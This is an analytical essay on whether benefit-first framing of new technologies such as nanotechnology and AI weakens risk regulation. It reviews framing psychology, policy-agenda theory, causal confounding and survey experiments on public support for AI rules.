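# Benefit-first and harm-first framing of new technologies, and its effect on risk regulation

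## The claim, and how a frame could change the rules

Benefit-first framing presents a new technology mainly through its expected gains, such as jobs, cures or economic growth, and treats the risks as obstacles or side conditions. Harm-first framing starts from the damage the technology might do and treats the gains as secondary. Governments have had to choose between them for genetic engineering since the 1970s, nanotechnology since about 2000 and artificial intelligence in the 2020s. The worry is that benefit-first framing leaves the public with weaker protection. Some research in psychology and political science supports this, but the claim is complicated by the fact that the people who choose a frame often have a stake in the rules that follow.

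Testing the worry requires a claim that evidence could contradict. Suppose two governments face the same technology and know the same things about its hazards, but one presents the benefits first and the other the harms. The claim is that some years later the first government will have weaker controls on the risks. The claim is about rules, so it would count against it if the public grew cheerful about the technology while strict laws stayed in place. The frame must also come before the rules it supposedly weakened.

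However, a government that wants people to buy and use a technology may regulate it firmly, since buyers trust products that somebody has checked. Or the frame may have no effect, because the party in power and the affected industries would have settled on the same rules anyway.

### The terms, and a yardstick for strictness

A frame is the consideration that a message or policy document puts first when defining an issue. A strategy paper can spend forty pages on hazards and still be benefit-first if it opens by defining the issue as national competitiveness and treats the hazards as barriers to adoption, so counting mentions of risk will not reveal the frame. A minister's warning that the country will fall behind its rivals is also benefit-first, despite its gloomy language, because it is about missing out on the technology's gains.

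A mandate is the legal or official statement of what a body must achieve. Examples include a statute that requires an agency to protect workers from toxic dust and a minister's letter that tells a new institute to speed up adoption of a technology. A dual mandate requires one body both to promote an industry and to regulate it. An agency hires staff, sets budgets and judges its own success by its mandate, so a frame written into the mandate can keep influencing the agency after people have forgotten the speeches that introduced it.

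Participation means which groups had a seat, a vote or a formal say when officials made a rule. These are worth distinguishing because a patients' group that sends in a written comment participates much less than a trade association with a vote on the drafting committee.

A risk control is a rule or practice that limits harm. Whether one control is stricter than another depends on five features.

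| Feature | Weaker control | Stricter control |
|---|---|---|
| Binding force | A voluntary code or pledge | A legal duty |
| Timing | Authorities act after harm appears | Developers must pass a check before release |
| Scope | A few products or firms, with exemptions | Everyone who makes, sells or uses the technology |
| Enforcement | Firms report on themselves | Inspections, fines, power to withdraw a product |
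| Money for oversight | New duties with no new budget | Staff and laboratories that match the size of the industry |

The five features do not always change in the same direction. A government may replace a voluntary code that covered a whole industry with a binding law that covers only its largest firms. Those two changes can't be meaningfully combined into one number, so it is more useful to say which features went up and which went down. The last row is the easiest to overlook, but a binding rule with broad scope and heavy fines does little if there are too few inspectors to enforce it.

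Stricter rules are also not always better. If ten years of good safety data lead a regulator to drop a licensing step, the weaker rule may well be right. The framing claim concerns rules that are weaker because of how the technology was first described, not because regulators learned more about the hazard.

### Two things that go by the name of framing

The most famous framing experiment concerned a disease, not a technology. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports a classroom questionnaire that asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak expected to kill 600 people. Program A would save 200 people. Program B offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72 percent chose A. Another 155 students read the same story with the programs described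 by deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Under Program D, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. A and C are the same program, as are B and D, but 22 percent of the second group chose C. The change of wording cut support for the certain option by 50 percentage points. University faculty and physicians showed the same reversal.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the result with prospect theory, their account of how people actually make risky choices. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and each additional unit counts for a little less than the one before. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the felt value of saving lives grows with the square root of the number. Saving 200 then feels worth about 14, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 feels worth about 8, so people take the certain option.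 Put the same numbers in as deaths and the order flips. A certain 400 deaths feels like a loss of 20, a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths feels like a loss of about 16, and people gamble. (In the full theory people also give moderate and high probabilities less weight than they deserve, which pushes the same way.)

This is an equivalence frame, in which the same information is worded once as a gain and once as a loss. Such frames can apply to risk controls too. Tversky and Kahneman report an unpublished study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein of a hypothetical vaccine that cut the chance of catching a disease from 20 to 10 percent. People liked the vaccine less when it was described as working in half of all cases than when it was described as giving full protection against one of two equally likely strains. By the same logic, a rule that eliminates one named hazard should look better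 than a rule that halves all of them, even when both prevent the same amount of harm.

In the disease problem, the students who read about deaths became more willing to gamble. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if talk of harm made people careful.

An emphasis frame stresses some facts over others, so the information differs from one frame to another. Druckman (2001) compares this kind of frame with one that presents the same information in different words. People's opinion of a Ku Klux Klan rally can depend on whether they hear about it as a matter of free speech or of public safety, which are different considerations. Their choice of program against a disease can depend on whether they hear about lives saved or lives lost, which are two ways of describing the same outcomes.

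Benefit-first policy nearly always uses emphasis framing. An equivalence frame would restate the hazard itself, for instance by reporting that 99 in 100 field trials pass without an accident instead of reporting that one in 100 has an accident. Strategy papers usually also discuss growth, which is a separate matter from the accident rate. Druckman and Lupia (2016) argue in *Using Frames to Make Scientific Communication Effective* that nobody can avoid emphasis. People can attend to only a few ideas at once, commonly estimated at five to nine, and a technology has far more features than that, so anyone explaining it must choose which to mention. In their example, if the press covers nanotechnology mainly through its scientific and economic benefits, readers may dwell on those and come to support its development.

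Someone who reverses a choice in the disease problem has been inconsistent, because only the wording changed, but someone who comes to like nanotechnology more after reading about cheap water filters may have learned something. So an effect of benefit-first framing does not necessarily indicate manipulation or even error, and the 50-point swing among Tversky and Kahneman's students is no guide to its size. Estimating that size requires experiments with emphasis frames about actual technologies, preferably with a comparison group that reads no frame.

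### How a frame could reach the rules

The simplest account of what an emphasis frame does to a person is a piece of arithmetic. Dennis Chong and James Druckman, two American political scientists, used it in *Framing Theory* (2007), borrowing from older work in psychology. An attitude is the sum of a person's considerations about something, each multiplied by how much it counts at that moment:

Attitude = (value of consideration 1 × its weight) + (value of consideration 2 × its weight) + …

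The values are how good or bad the thing looks on each count. The weights add up to one.

Suppose an official rates a new technology at +3 for its benefits and −4 for its risks. If she weights both equally, her attitude is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 4 = −0.5, so she is mildly against it. If a benefit-first briefing raises the weight on benefits to 0.7 and leaves 0.3 for risks, her attitude becomes 2.1 − 1.2 = +0.9, and she is in favor. A harm-first briefing that reverses those weights gives 0.9 − 2.8 = −1.9. Her beliefs about the benefits and risks are the same in all three cases, and only the attention she gives to each changes.

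This official moves from opposition to support once the weight on benefits passes four sevenths, or about 0.57, which is close to an even split. A colleague who rates the benefits at only +1 and the risks at −4 would need a weight above 0.8, and at 0.7 her overall score is still −0.5. Frames should therefore matter most to people who see both large benefits and large risks, and barely at all to people who have already decided that a technology has no real benefits or no real risks. Many officials who draft technology rules presumably belong to the first group, and many campaigners to the second.

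A briefing can also change the values. If the official learns that the accident rate is lower than she had thought, her −4 might become −2, and at equal weights her attitude rises to +0.5. Real policy documents change both the weights and the values, so it is hard to tell from the outcome alone whether people shifted their attention or updated their beliefs.

There is also some evidence that talking about benefits changes what people believe about risk, even when the talk contains no information about risk. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) tries to explain why people think something is less risky the more beneficial they think it is. In practice, risky activities that survive tend to be useful, because people stop those that are dangerous and useless. The paper proposes that people judge both risk and benefit from a general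 good or bad feeling about the thing, which psychologists call "affect". A heuristic is a mental short cut.

In the first of their two studies, 54 Australian psychology students rated 23 activities and technologies for risk and for benefit. Some students had about five seconds per item, and the others could take their time. A short cut should show up more when people have no time to think, and it did. Across participants, the average correlation between the two ratings was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it, and the correlation was more strongly negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items. A second comparison in the same data, of correlations within each person's own ratings, was only borderline statistically significant, so this study alone is weak evidence.

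The second study bears directly on benefit-first framing. Finucane and colleagues gave undergraduates at the University of Oregon short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. (The paper gives 213 participants, though its four groups add up to 219.) Each student read about high benefits, low benefits, high risks or low risks, and rated every technology before and after. The high-benefit text on nuclear power, much like the first page of a government strategy, covers freedom from imported oil, almost unlimited supply and a contribution to national prosperity. It doesn't mention accidents or waste. Average judged risk fell after the high-benefit text for all three technologies. Information about risk also changed judged benefit. After students read that nuclear power's risk was low, its judged risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and its judged benefit, which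 the text had not mentioned, rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

These averages show a real but inconsistent tendency, and they include many people whose ratings did not change. The texts shifted the intended rating in only half of the 657 attempts. When they did, the other rating moved as the theory predicts in 45 percent of cases, did not change in 31 percent, and moved in the opposite direction in 23 percent.

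Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second study with the same texts and a larger sample of 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, and again found that judgments of risk and benefit move in opposite directions. One of the four predictions failed: telling people that a technology has low benefits did not make them think it riskier. That failure matters little for the claim about framing, because a benefit-first government emphasizes how large the benefits are. Efendic and colleagues also point out that neither their study nor the original measured whether feeling links the two judgments. People might instead reason, without relying on feeling, that a technology in wide and profitable use is probably safe.

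Combined with the weighting model, this means that a benefit-first message raises the weight on the official's +3 and may also shrink her −4. If her risk score changes from −4 to −3 while the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, her attitude is +1.2 instead of +0.9.

Someone who favors a technology may still want strict rules for it. An official might like nuclear power and want inspectors at every plant, and might even like it because of the inspectors. The low-risk text in the Oregon study gives strict control as the reason to feel safe, stating that the government heavily monitors the industry and keeps regulators on site. An experiment that measures only support for a technology therefore cannot show whether people want weaker rules, and researchers have to ask separately what controls people want.

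The third route from frame to rule runs through institutions and takes decades. Its main source is the work of political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones on why American policy tends to change little for long periods and then change abruptly. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), the outline for the book that became *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, describes a study of eight issues over the twentieth century, including nuclear power, pesticides, tobacco, car safety and child abuse. Baumgartner and Jones coded press coverage, congressional records, lists of associations, regulatory data and independent measures of how bad each problem was. Their most relevant ideas here are the policy image and the policy venue. A policy image is the mixture of facts and emotional appeals through which people understand a policy. It is similar to a frame,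 but it belongs to a whole debate rather than one message. A policy venue is an institution with the authority to decide, such as a congressional committee, a court, an agency or a state government.

Baumgartner and Jones distinguish two ways for an issue to rise. In one, a "wave of enthusiasm", the public and politicians are excited about something new, and government officials and industry leaders use the moment to build agencies, committees and programs that support it. Once these exist, the people inside them handle the issue among themselves, outsiders lose interest or have no way in, and policy changes only in small steps. Baumgartner and Jones call this a policy monopoly. Nuclear power and pesticides both had waves of enthusiasm in the 1950s. In 1955 Americans expected nuclear electricity "too cheap to meter". In 1957 officials at the Department of Agriculture persuaded others that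 they could wipe out the fire ant, and had planes spray pesticide over nearly the whole South.

A "wave of criticism" works in the opposite direction. Opponents attach a new image to the issue, which gives other venues a reason to get involved. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, trace this pattern in civilian nuclear power policy. While nuclear power was associated with economic progress and technical expertise, a small community of specialists ran it. Their monopoly began to collapse when critics raised images of danger and environmental damage. Newcomers to such a field tend to want change, and may insist on rewriting the rules and dividing up authority. The new institutions often remain long after the public has lost interest.

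This account makes a different prediction from the two psychological ones. If a frame works only by shifting attention, its effect should fade when the next message arrives, but if it works by building institutions, the effect can last for decades and then end abruptly. Benefit-first framing would then lead to weak controls for a long time, followed by many strict ones in a short period, so a study done five years after the launch will get a different result from one done after thirty. However, the eight issues are all American, and Baumgartner and Jones stress that the American system, with its overlapping jurisdictions, gives critics unusually many places to challenge a policy. In a country with one ministry in charge, the weak controls might last much longer before strict ones replace them.

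### Who chose the frame?

A frame could weaken the rules in these ways, but showing that one did is harder because governments are not exposed to frames at random.

A frame can determine who is invited to discuss a technology. A ministry that announces a conference on a technology's economic promise will naturally invite investors, manufacturers and trade officials, whereas toxicologists and unions would be higher on the list for a conference on its hazards. The resulting rules may then reflect who attended more than anything in the opening speech.

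The frame also depends on who is lobbying whom. *The Two Faces of Framing* (Baumgartner and Mahoney, 2007) reports that 28 of 82 lobbyists interviewed in the European Union, about a third, said they changed their arguments to suit the person they were talking to. One trade association representative working on the EU's chemicals law talked to Green members of the European Parliament about testing dangerous substances before wasting effort on salt, and to members on the left about two million jobs. The other 54 kept to a single message, some because they dealt with only one institution and some because they did not want to look slippery. In either case, advocates have a frame they prefer, and an industry that already has access to a ministry can influence how its strategy frames a technology as well as the text of the rule.

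No single lobbyist controls which frame wins, though. That depends partly on advocates and partly on events, crises and scientific discoveries, and then on people copying the emphasis of those around them. Baumgartner and Mahoney give the example of the Bolkestein Directive, a proposal to complete the EU's internal market in services, which public debate turned into a story about "Polish plumbers" taking French jobs. They conclude, and it applies here too, that researchers can't explain how a whole debate shifts by studying only how individuals frame issues, but would miss what started the shift if they studied only the whole debate.

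The third difficulty is confounding, in which a third factor affects both the frame and the rules and makes them look causally linked. One such factor is a change of government. A party that dislikes regulation may win office, rename the strategy and cut the inspectorate, in which case the new name did not cause the cuts. Another is new evidence about the hazard. An accident can lead a government to talk about harm and adopt strict rules in the same month. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues describe a similar problem in American crime policy in the late 1960s. Press coverage of crime, public concern about it and congressional hearings on it all rose together, Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Crime itself was also rising. They conclude that nobody can say which of the three kinds of attention was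 the primary cause.

Rules also shape later frames. Baumgartner and Jones argue in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* that institutions are products of policy as well as causes of it, though political scientists often treat them as fixed. An agency set up to promote an industry will keep issuing benefit-first documents because that is its job. The agency's light rules come from the same earlier decision, so finding them alongside benefit-first documents does not show that the documents caused the rules.

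Two terms help to sort this out. The total effect of a frame is the whole difference it makes to the rules, including any difference that comes about because it changed who took part. The direct effect is the difference that remains when the same people take part either way. Pretend for a moment that one score out of ten could capture strictness, and that the scores for four situations were these (the numbers are invented):

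| | Balanced committee | Industry-heavy committee |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-first frame | 8 | 5 |
| Benefit-first frame | 6 | 4 |

Suppose also that harm-first governments tend to appoint balanced committees and benefit-first governments industry-heavy ones. An observer sees an 8 in the harm-first country and a 4 in the benefit-first one, so the total effect is four points. With a balanced committee in both, the frame alone would have made a difference of two points, and the other two came from the appointments. With an industry-heavy committee in both, the frame would have made a difference of only one point. The direct effect can thus depend on which committee is held fixed, so a study that reports a direct effect should specify the committee's makeup.

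If a benefit-first frame weakens rules mostly by influencing who is appointed to write them, a government could keep its benefit-first strategy and fix the rules by changing the committee's members. If the frame mostly affects the rules directly, even a balanced committee with a benefit-first mandate would write weak rules, so the mandate would need to change.

What we learn from comparing cases with similar committees depends on whether the frame or the committee came first. If the frame came first and shaped the committee, the comparison removes the part of the frame's influence that ran through the committee and leaves its direct effect. If the committee came first and chose the frame, the comparison removes a confounder and leaves the frame's whole effect. The statistics look the same in both situations, so we can only tell them apart with dated records that show when the invitations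 went out, who drafted the first strategy, and whether the industry was already advising the ministry before drafting began.

Some kinds of evidence separate the two effects better than others. Experiments that randomly assign frames to similar people come close to measuring a direct effect, since the frame cannot change who is answering, but they measure opinions and hypothetical votes rather than rules in force. The most informative historical cases are those in which either the frame or the participants changed, but not both. If a standing committee gets a new mission statement but keeps its members, any change in its rules points to a direct effect. Participation is the more likely cause if the members change while the mission stays the same, and that explanation can be compared with separate research on who influences rules. Rules that the frame should not affect also provide a useful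 comparison. For example, if a government's biotechnology controls weaken after it relaunches its biotechnology policy as a growth strategy, but its rules on food hygiene and building safety weaken in the same years, the more likely cause is that the government was cutting regulation everywhere.

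## Experiments on public support for regulation

Survey experiments test a frame by dividing a sample at random. One group reads about a technology's benefits, another reads about its dangers, and a control group reads nothing or only a definition. Because the groups are random, they should differ only in what they read. An ordinary survey lacks this protection. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyzed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on respondents' politics and on whether they thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. A respondent in that survey might want laws because she fears AI, or she might have taken both views from her party.

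People can like a technology and still want firm rules for it, so the most relevant studies are the few that measured both attitudes. These studies use different scales, so their effects are easier to compare as percentages of each scale's length. A shift of 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 7, which is 6 points long, is 3.5 percent, while a shift of 5.4 on a scale from −100 to 100 is only 2.7 percent.

### Nanotechnology and genetically modified food

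Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a meter, suited early experiments because few people knew anything about it. *Framing Effects on Public Opinion about Nanotechnology* (Cobb, 2005) tested several frames in a national survey of Americans. The frames changed opinions consistently but only slightly. Those that named specific risks or benefits had more influence than those about the merits of science in general, and benefit frames were somewhat weaker than risk frames. If the same holds for government documents, a strategy that promises a particular cure should persuade more people than one that praises innovation.

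Pollsters had found that the few people who claimed to know about nanotechnology were much more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks. This suggested that support would grow as more people learned about it. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) tested this "familiarity hypothesis". If it were true, governments could inform people about nanotechnology without needing to frame it.

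In *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues reported a survey experiment with 1,850 Americans, whose views of the risk were largely driven by feeling. According to a summary of this research published by Pew Charitable Trusts (2009), some 80 percent of participants had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet 90 percent had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. After receiving balanced information about both, participants split according to their values. Those who prize individual enterprise tended to become more impressed by the benefits, while those who prize equality and community tended to become more worried about the risks. Averages can hide such shifts, since a text that moves half its readers up by five points and the other half down by five has an average effect of zero.

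In *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions About Emergent Technologies* (2011), James Druckman and Toby Bolsen tested how much facts add to a frame's persuasiveness. Their experiments on carbon nanotubes and genetically modified food involved 621 voters, some of whom they contacted again later. Arguments that cited facts were hardly more persuasive than arguments without them. Once people had formed a clear opinion, they interpreted new facts in ways that supported it, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. The first frame a person encounters may therefore matter for longer than its immediate effect suggests, because it affects how she interprets later information.

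### Messages about AI

The earliest of the AI experiments used very short texts. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020, well before ChatGPT. Everyone read a definition of AI. One group also read a sentence saying that some people think AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. A second group read that some people think AI brings dangers and could end humanity, a third read both sentences in random order, and a fourth read neither. Respondents then gave their views on developing AI, funding AI research and banning AI, which the researchers averaged into one score from 0 to 4.

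Average support was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the frightening one and 2.50 with neither sentence. The 0.18 gap between the hopeful and frightening sentences is 4.5 percent of the scale, and it was the only statistically significant difference between text groups. Pictures alone made no clear difference, but they did in combination with the sentences. Support was 2.70 among people who saw the hopeful sentence with images of Siri and Alexa, and 2.22 among those who saw the frightening one with images of killer robots from films. Only one of the three questions, about a ban, concerned a rule, so the average can't be used to tell whether people changed their minds about rules.

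In May 2024, a team of American researchers tested longer texts on 3,165 people from an online panel, matched to the census by age, gender, education, region and race. One group read a 426-word mock news article titled "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", which covered more accurate diagnosis, more efficient work, facial recognition for public safety and personalized teaching. Another group read a 405-word article on the same topics with the opposite slant, in which students might no longer learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers. The control group read only a one-sentence definition.

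On a scale from 1 to 7, the benefit article raised support for developing AI by 0.24, or 4 percent of the scale, and the risk article lowered it by 0.67, or 11 percent. The published text gives the same two figures for a separate question, on whether the benefits outweigh the risks, which may be a coincidence or an error. The researchers also asked how important it is for the federal government to regulate AI's development. Before collecting the data, they predicted that the benefit article would lower this rating, but it did not. The risk article raised it by 0.21, or 3.5 percent.

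The researchers excluded anyone in the two article groups who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, but they could not apply this rule to the control group, which had no article. The final control group had 1,330 people and the article groups had 829 and 877. If all three groups started at the same size, about a third of the people assigned an article were excluded. If impatient people hold different views of AI, excluding them could account for some of the measured effect.

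Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested a narrower message on 2,142 Americans in 2025. Readers of the positive text learned that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8 percent by 2050, and by 40 percent if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Readers of the negative text learned that putting AI into every Google search would use 29.2 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, as much as Ireland uses. Half of each group read that the information came from a scientific source, and half that it came from a news article. A control group read nothing.

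These texts had a large effect on what people believed. On a scale from −100 to 100, belief that AI would help the environment rose by 20.5 points after the positive text and fell by 29.4 after the negative one. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, which averaged 41.65 in the control group, moved much less. It fell by 4.2 points after the positive text and rose by 5.4 after the negative one.

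The statistical evidence for these two smaller effects is borderline. A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the text did nothing, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05. Brodeur and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction and so halve the usual p-value. Even so, the fall after the positive text has a p-value of 0.069, which misses the threshold. The rise after the negative text has a p-value of 0.027, but the more common two-sided test would double it to 0.054. Both estimates have a margin of error of roughly 5.6 points either way.

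Brodeur and colleagues list "lower support for regulation" among the effects of positive messages in their abstract, with no qualification, but acknowledge in the body of the paper that the pooled result is not significant at the 5 percent level. Someone who read only the abstract would think the experiment had confirmed the claim that benefit-first framing weakens demand for rules, when it found a small effect in that direction that may be due to chance.

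Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran the largest of the experiments, surveying 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Everyone outside the control group read a three-paragraph statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician. The optimistic politician expected higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote the technology. The pessimistic one expected worse conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. A third, balanced statement combined the two. Readers had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing.

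In the control group, 64 percent said that politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 2.6 percentage points, and the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7. This is the clearest evidence that benefit-first talk can reduce public demand for government action, because the sample is large enough to detect a small effect. However, "intervene" is vague. People who had just read a promise to promote AI might have said yes because they wanted that promotion, which would hide some of the fall in demand for controls. The statements also combined a forecast with a policy, so readers may have been responding to the promised policy rather than to the emphasis on benefits or harms.

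### Why warnings have more effect

| Experiment | What people rated | After the benefit text | After the harm text |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, May 2024 | Support for developing AI (1 to 7) | +0.24 (4% of the scale) | −0.67 (11%) |
| News articles, May 2024 | Importance of federal regulation (1 to 7) | No detectable change | +0.21 (3.5%) |
| Brodeur and colleagues | AI's effect on the environment (−100 to 100) | +20.5 (10%) | −29.4 (15%) |
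| Brodeur and colleagues | Stricter environmental rules for AI firms (−100 to 100) | −4.2 (2.1%), possibly chance | +5.4 (2.7%) |
| Battiston and colleagues | Whether politicians should intervene (share saying yes) | −2.6 points | +6.7 points |

The harm text had the larger effect in every row, but the evidence for a real difference is uneven. The gap is clear for the news articles and the political statements. In the environmental experiment, the two effects on regulation differ by only 1.2 points, far less than the margin of error on either, so the fact that only one is statistically significant is weak evidence of a difference. The one-sentence frames in 2020 were equally strong, each 0.09 from the control group.

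Where harm texts do shift support more than benefit texts, the limits of the scale don't explain the difference. Most people already favor regulation, so support has more room to fall than to rise. In the control group of the three-country experiment, 64 percent favored intervention and 36 percent did not, yet the benefit text lowered support less than the harm text raised it.

Another possible explanation, that benefit texts tell people what they already think, fits only some of the evidence. In the research behind *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for advocates from the FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit in Washington, people generally saw technology as a tool for making life easier, and so as basically good. But in the three-country experiment, 66 percent of the control group expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and the pessimistic statement still had a larger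 effect than the optimistic one. Surprise does seem to matter for individuals, since the optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic beforehand, but it doesn't explain why warnings have a larger effect on average.

The texts might also differ in strength, since nobody can guarantee that a hopeful article is exactly as persuasive as a worrying one. The positive environmental text was about buildings, whereas the negative one was about AI in general. But the warnings also changed people's views on matters the texts didn't discuss. Reading about electricity use lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points on the 200-point scale, while the positive text did not change them significantly. In the 2024 experiment, the risk article lowered trust in science to solve problems and raised agreement, by 0.31 on the 7-point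 scale, that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. The benefit article did neither.

I think the most plausible explanation is that a warning gives people a reason to want rules, but a list of benefits doesn't give them a reason to oppose rules. Learning that AI will improve diagnosis, for example, doesn't make inspection of medical software seem unnecessary. To reduce support for regulation, a text would probably have to argue that rules keep the public from getting the benefits, which neither the 2024 article nor the environmental text did.

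A government that stressed benefits first would face a public less eager for regulation than one that stressed harms first. In the three-country experiment, support for intervention was 9.3 percentage points lower after the optimistic statement than after the pessimistic one. Most of that gap arose because warnings raised support, and little of it because talk of benefits lowered support. Majorities favored intervention after either statement, roughly 61 percent after the optimistic one and 71 percent after the pessimistic one.

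### Support for promoting the technology

Benefit texts strongly affect support for government help for a technology. In the environmental experiment, the positive text raised support for subsidizing AI-enabled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, more than three times the change in support for regulation. The negative text lowered support for the subsidy by 6.3 points, but that effect disappears when the analysis doesn't control for background characteristics such as age and trust. The positive text also made people more inclined to buy AI-enabled thermostats, fridges and washing machines, while the negative text had no clear effect. The subsidy question closely matched the positive text, which was about energy use in buildings, so 15.4 points is probably near the largest effect such a message can have.

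Battiston and colleagues found a similar result, though the match was less obvious. Support for innovation-related tax credits rose by 3.3 percentage points after the optimistic statement and 3.6 after the balanced one.

If benefit-first framing wins public money for an industry and leaves support for regulation unchanged, the industry grows but the inspectorate may not. The inspectorate would then have more to oversee with the same resources, which could weaken protection even if no rule is repealed and surveys show as much public support for regulation as before.

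### Who delivers the message

Brodeur and colleagues found little evidence that the source of a message changes its effect. They attributed nearly identical texts to either a scientific source or a news source. The largest effects on support for regulation came from the negative text with a scientific source, which raised support by 7.6 points, and the positive text with a news source, which lowered it by 6.0 points. But when they compared the two sources directly, only one of the many outcomes they measured differed significantly, about as many as chance would produce. That outcome was preference for an AI-enabled fridge.

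So the content mattered, but whether it came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference. That doesn't settle whether messengers matter in politics, because many people regard both scientists and journalists as fairly neutral. People might respond very differently to a minister, a chief executive or a bereaved parent.

### Competing messages and fading effects

Outside a survey, people who hear a minister praise AI will also hear someone criticize it. In the 2020 experiment, the group that read both the hopeful and the frightening sentence averaged 2.55. This was between the averages of the groups that read only one, and not reliably different from either. Each sentence alone had so small an effect that there was little for the other to cancel.

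The balanced political statement in 2024 is a better test of whether the two framings cancel out. It raised demand for intervention by 4.0 percentage points. The midpoint between the optimistic and pessimistic effects was about 2, so readers who got both sides ended up closer to those who read only the warning. Critics of a benefit-first government may therefore be able to raise demand for intervention even when people also hear the government's message.

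In the nanotechnology research, a balanced text divided people according to their values. In Battiston and colleagues' research on AI, by contrast, statements mostly weakened people's earlier views. Optimists responded more to bad news and pessimists to good news, and the effects did not differ significantly by political ideology. This may be because automation and AI had not yet become partisan topics in late 2024, so people had no party position to defend. If parties do take sides, such statements could divide people as the nanotechnology text did.

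Benefit-first and harm-first frames differ in what a message puts first, so the cleanest test would keep every fact the same and reverse only the order. The 2020 experiment could provide this test because one group read both sentences in random order, but that group's average of 2.55 combines the two orders. The other AI experiments changed the facts along with the emphasis. They therefore measure the effect of hearing only about benefits or only about harms, which is a stronger treatment than a strategy paper that opens with growth and discusses the risks later.

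The effects also fade. About two months after the three-country survey, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the same people again and found no difference between the groups in demand for intervention or in support for any particular policy. The smaller sample could easily have missed a remaining effect of two or three points, but an effect of six or seven would probably have shown up. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government happened in the months between, and may have outweighed any effect of a three-paragraph statement. Either way, a single message seems too weak to keep public demand for rules low or high for long, and a lasting frame would need repetition or an institution that keeps acting on it.

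### Asking about particular rules

General questions such as "Should politicians intervene?" and "How important is regulation?" don't measure whether people want a voluntary code or a license, or who they think should pay for inspectors. When Battiston and colleagues asked which policies people preferred, the answers did not follow the general demand for intervention. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for constraints on big technology companies, redistribution and education. Perhaps any discussion of AI, whatever its tone, makes people think something should be done.

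FrameWorks Institute asked more precise questions. In three survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, with a total of 7,867 American adults, it tested 32 short messages against control groups that read nothing. The questions covered independent audits of training data, permission to use personal data, the right to sue over harmful products and a federal commission to regulate AI, so they come close to measuring how strict people want regulation to be. But the survey results that it published to support its recommendations concern beliefs, not support for regulation. For example, describing AI as an "echo" of the interests of powerful people raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5 percent relative to the control group. The guide's evidence linking messages to support for regulation comes from interviews and discussion groups, in which participants suggested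 rules themselves. With 32 messages and several sets of questions, some significant results would appear by chance. And since none of the messages presented only AI's benefits, we can't tell from this research whether such a message would reduce support for audits or lawsuits.

The purpose of a rule can also act as a frame. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected the choice. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether government or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Before choosing, respondents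 read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks in the workplace, policing or warfare.

People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation, an effect about four times as large as that of either other feature. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and not statistically significant in China. A government that presents its AI rules as a boost to innovation is therefore choosing the less popular of the two purposes, at least with the general public, though proposals that aimed at innovation still scored above the midpoint when people rated them one at a time. Respondents with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs, who are the people most likely to help write rules, also favored safety, but by a smaller margin than others did.

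### From a survey answer to a law

These effects all come from a single reading. Participants had to stay on the page for 30 seconds or pass a quiz, so they paid more attention than most people give a minister's speech, and they saw no opposing message. Both conditions probably exaggerate the effect of one message. But a government can repeat its frame for a decade through speeches, school programs and advertising, and a one-off experiment can't measure the cumulative effect.

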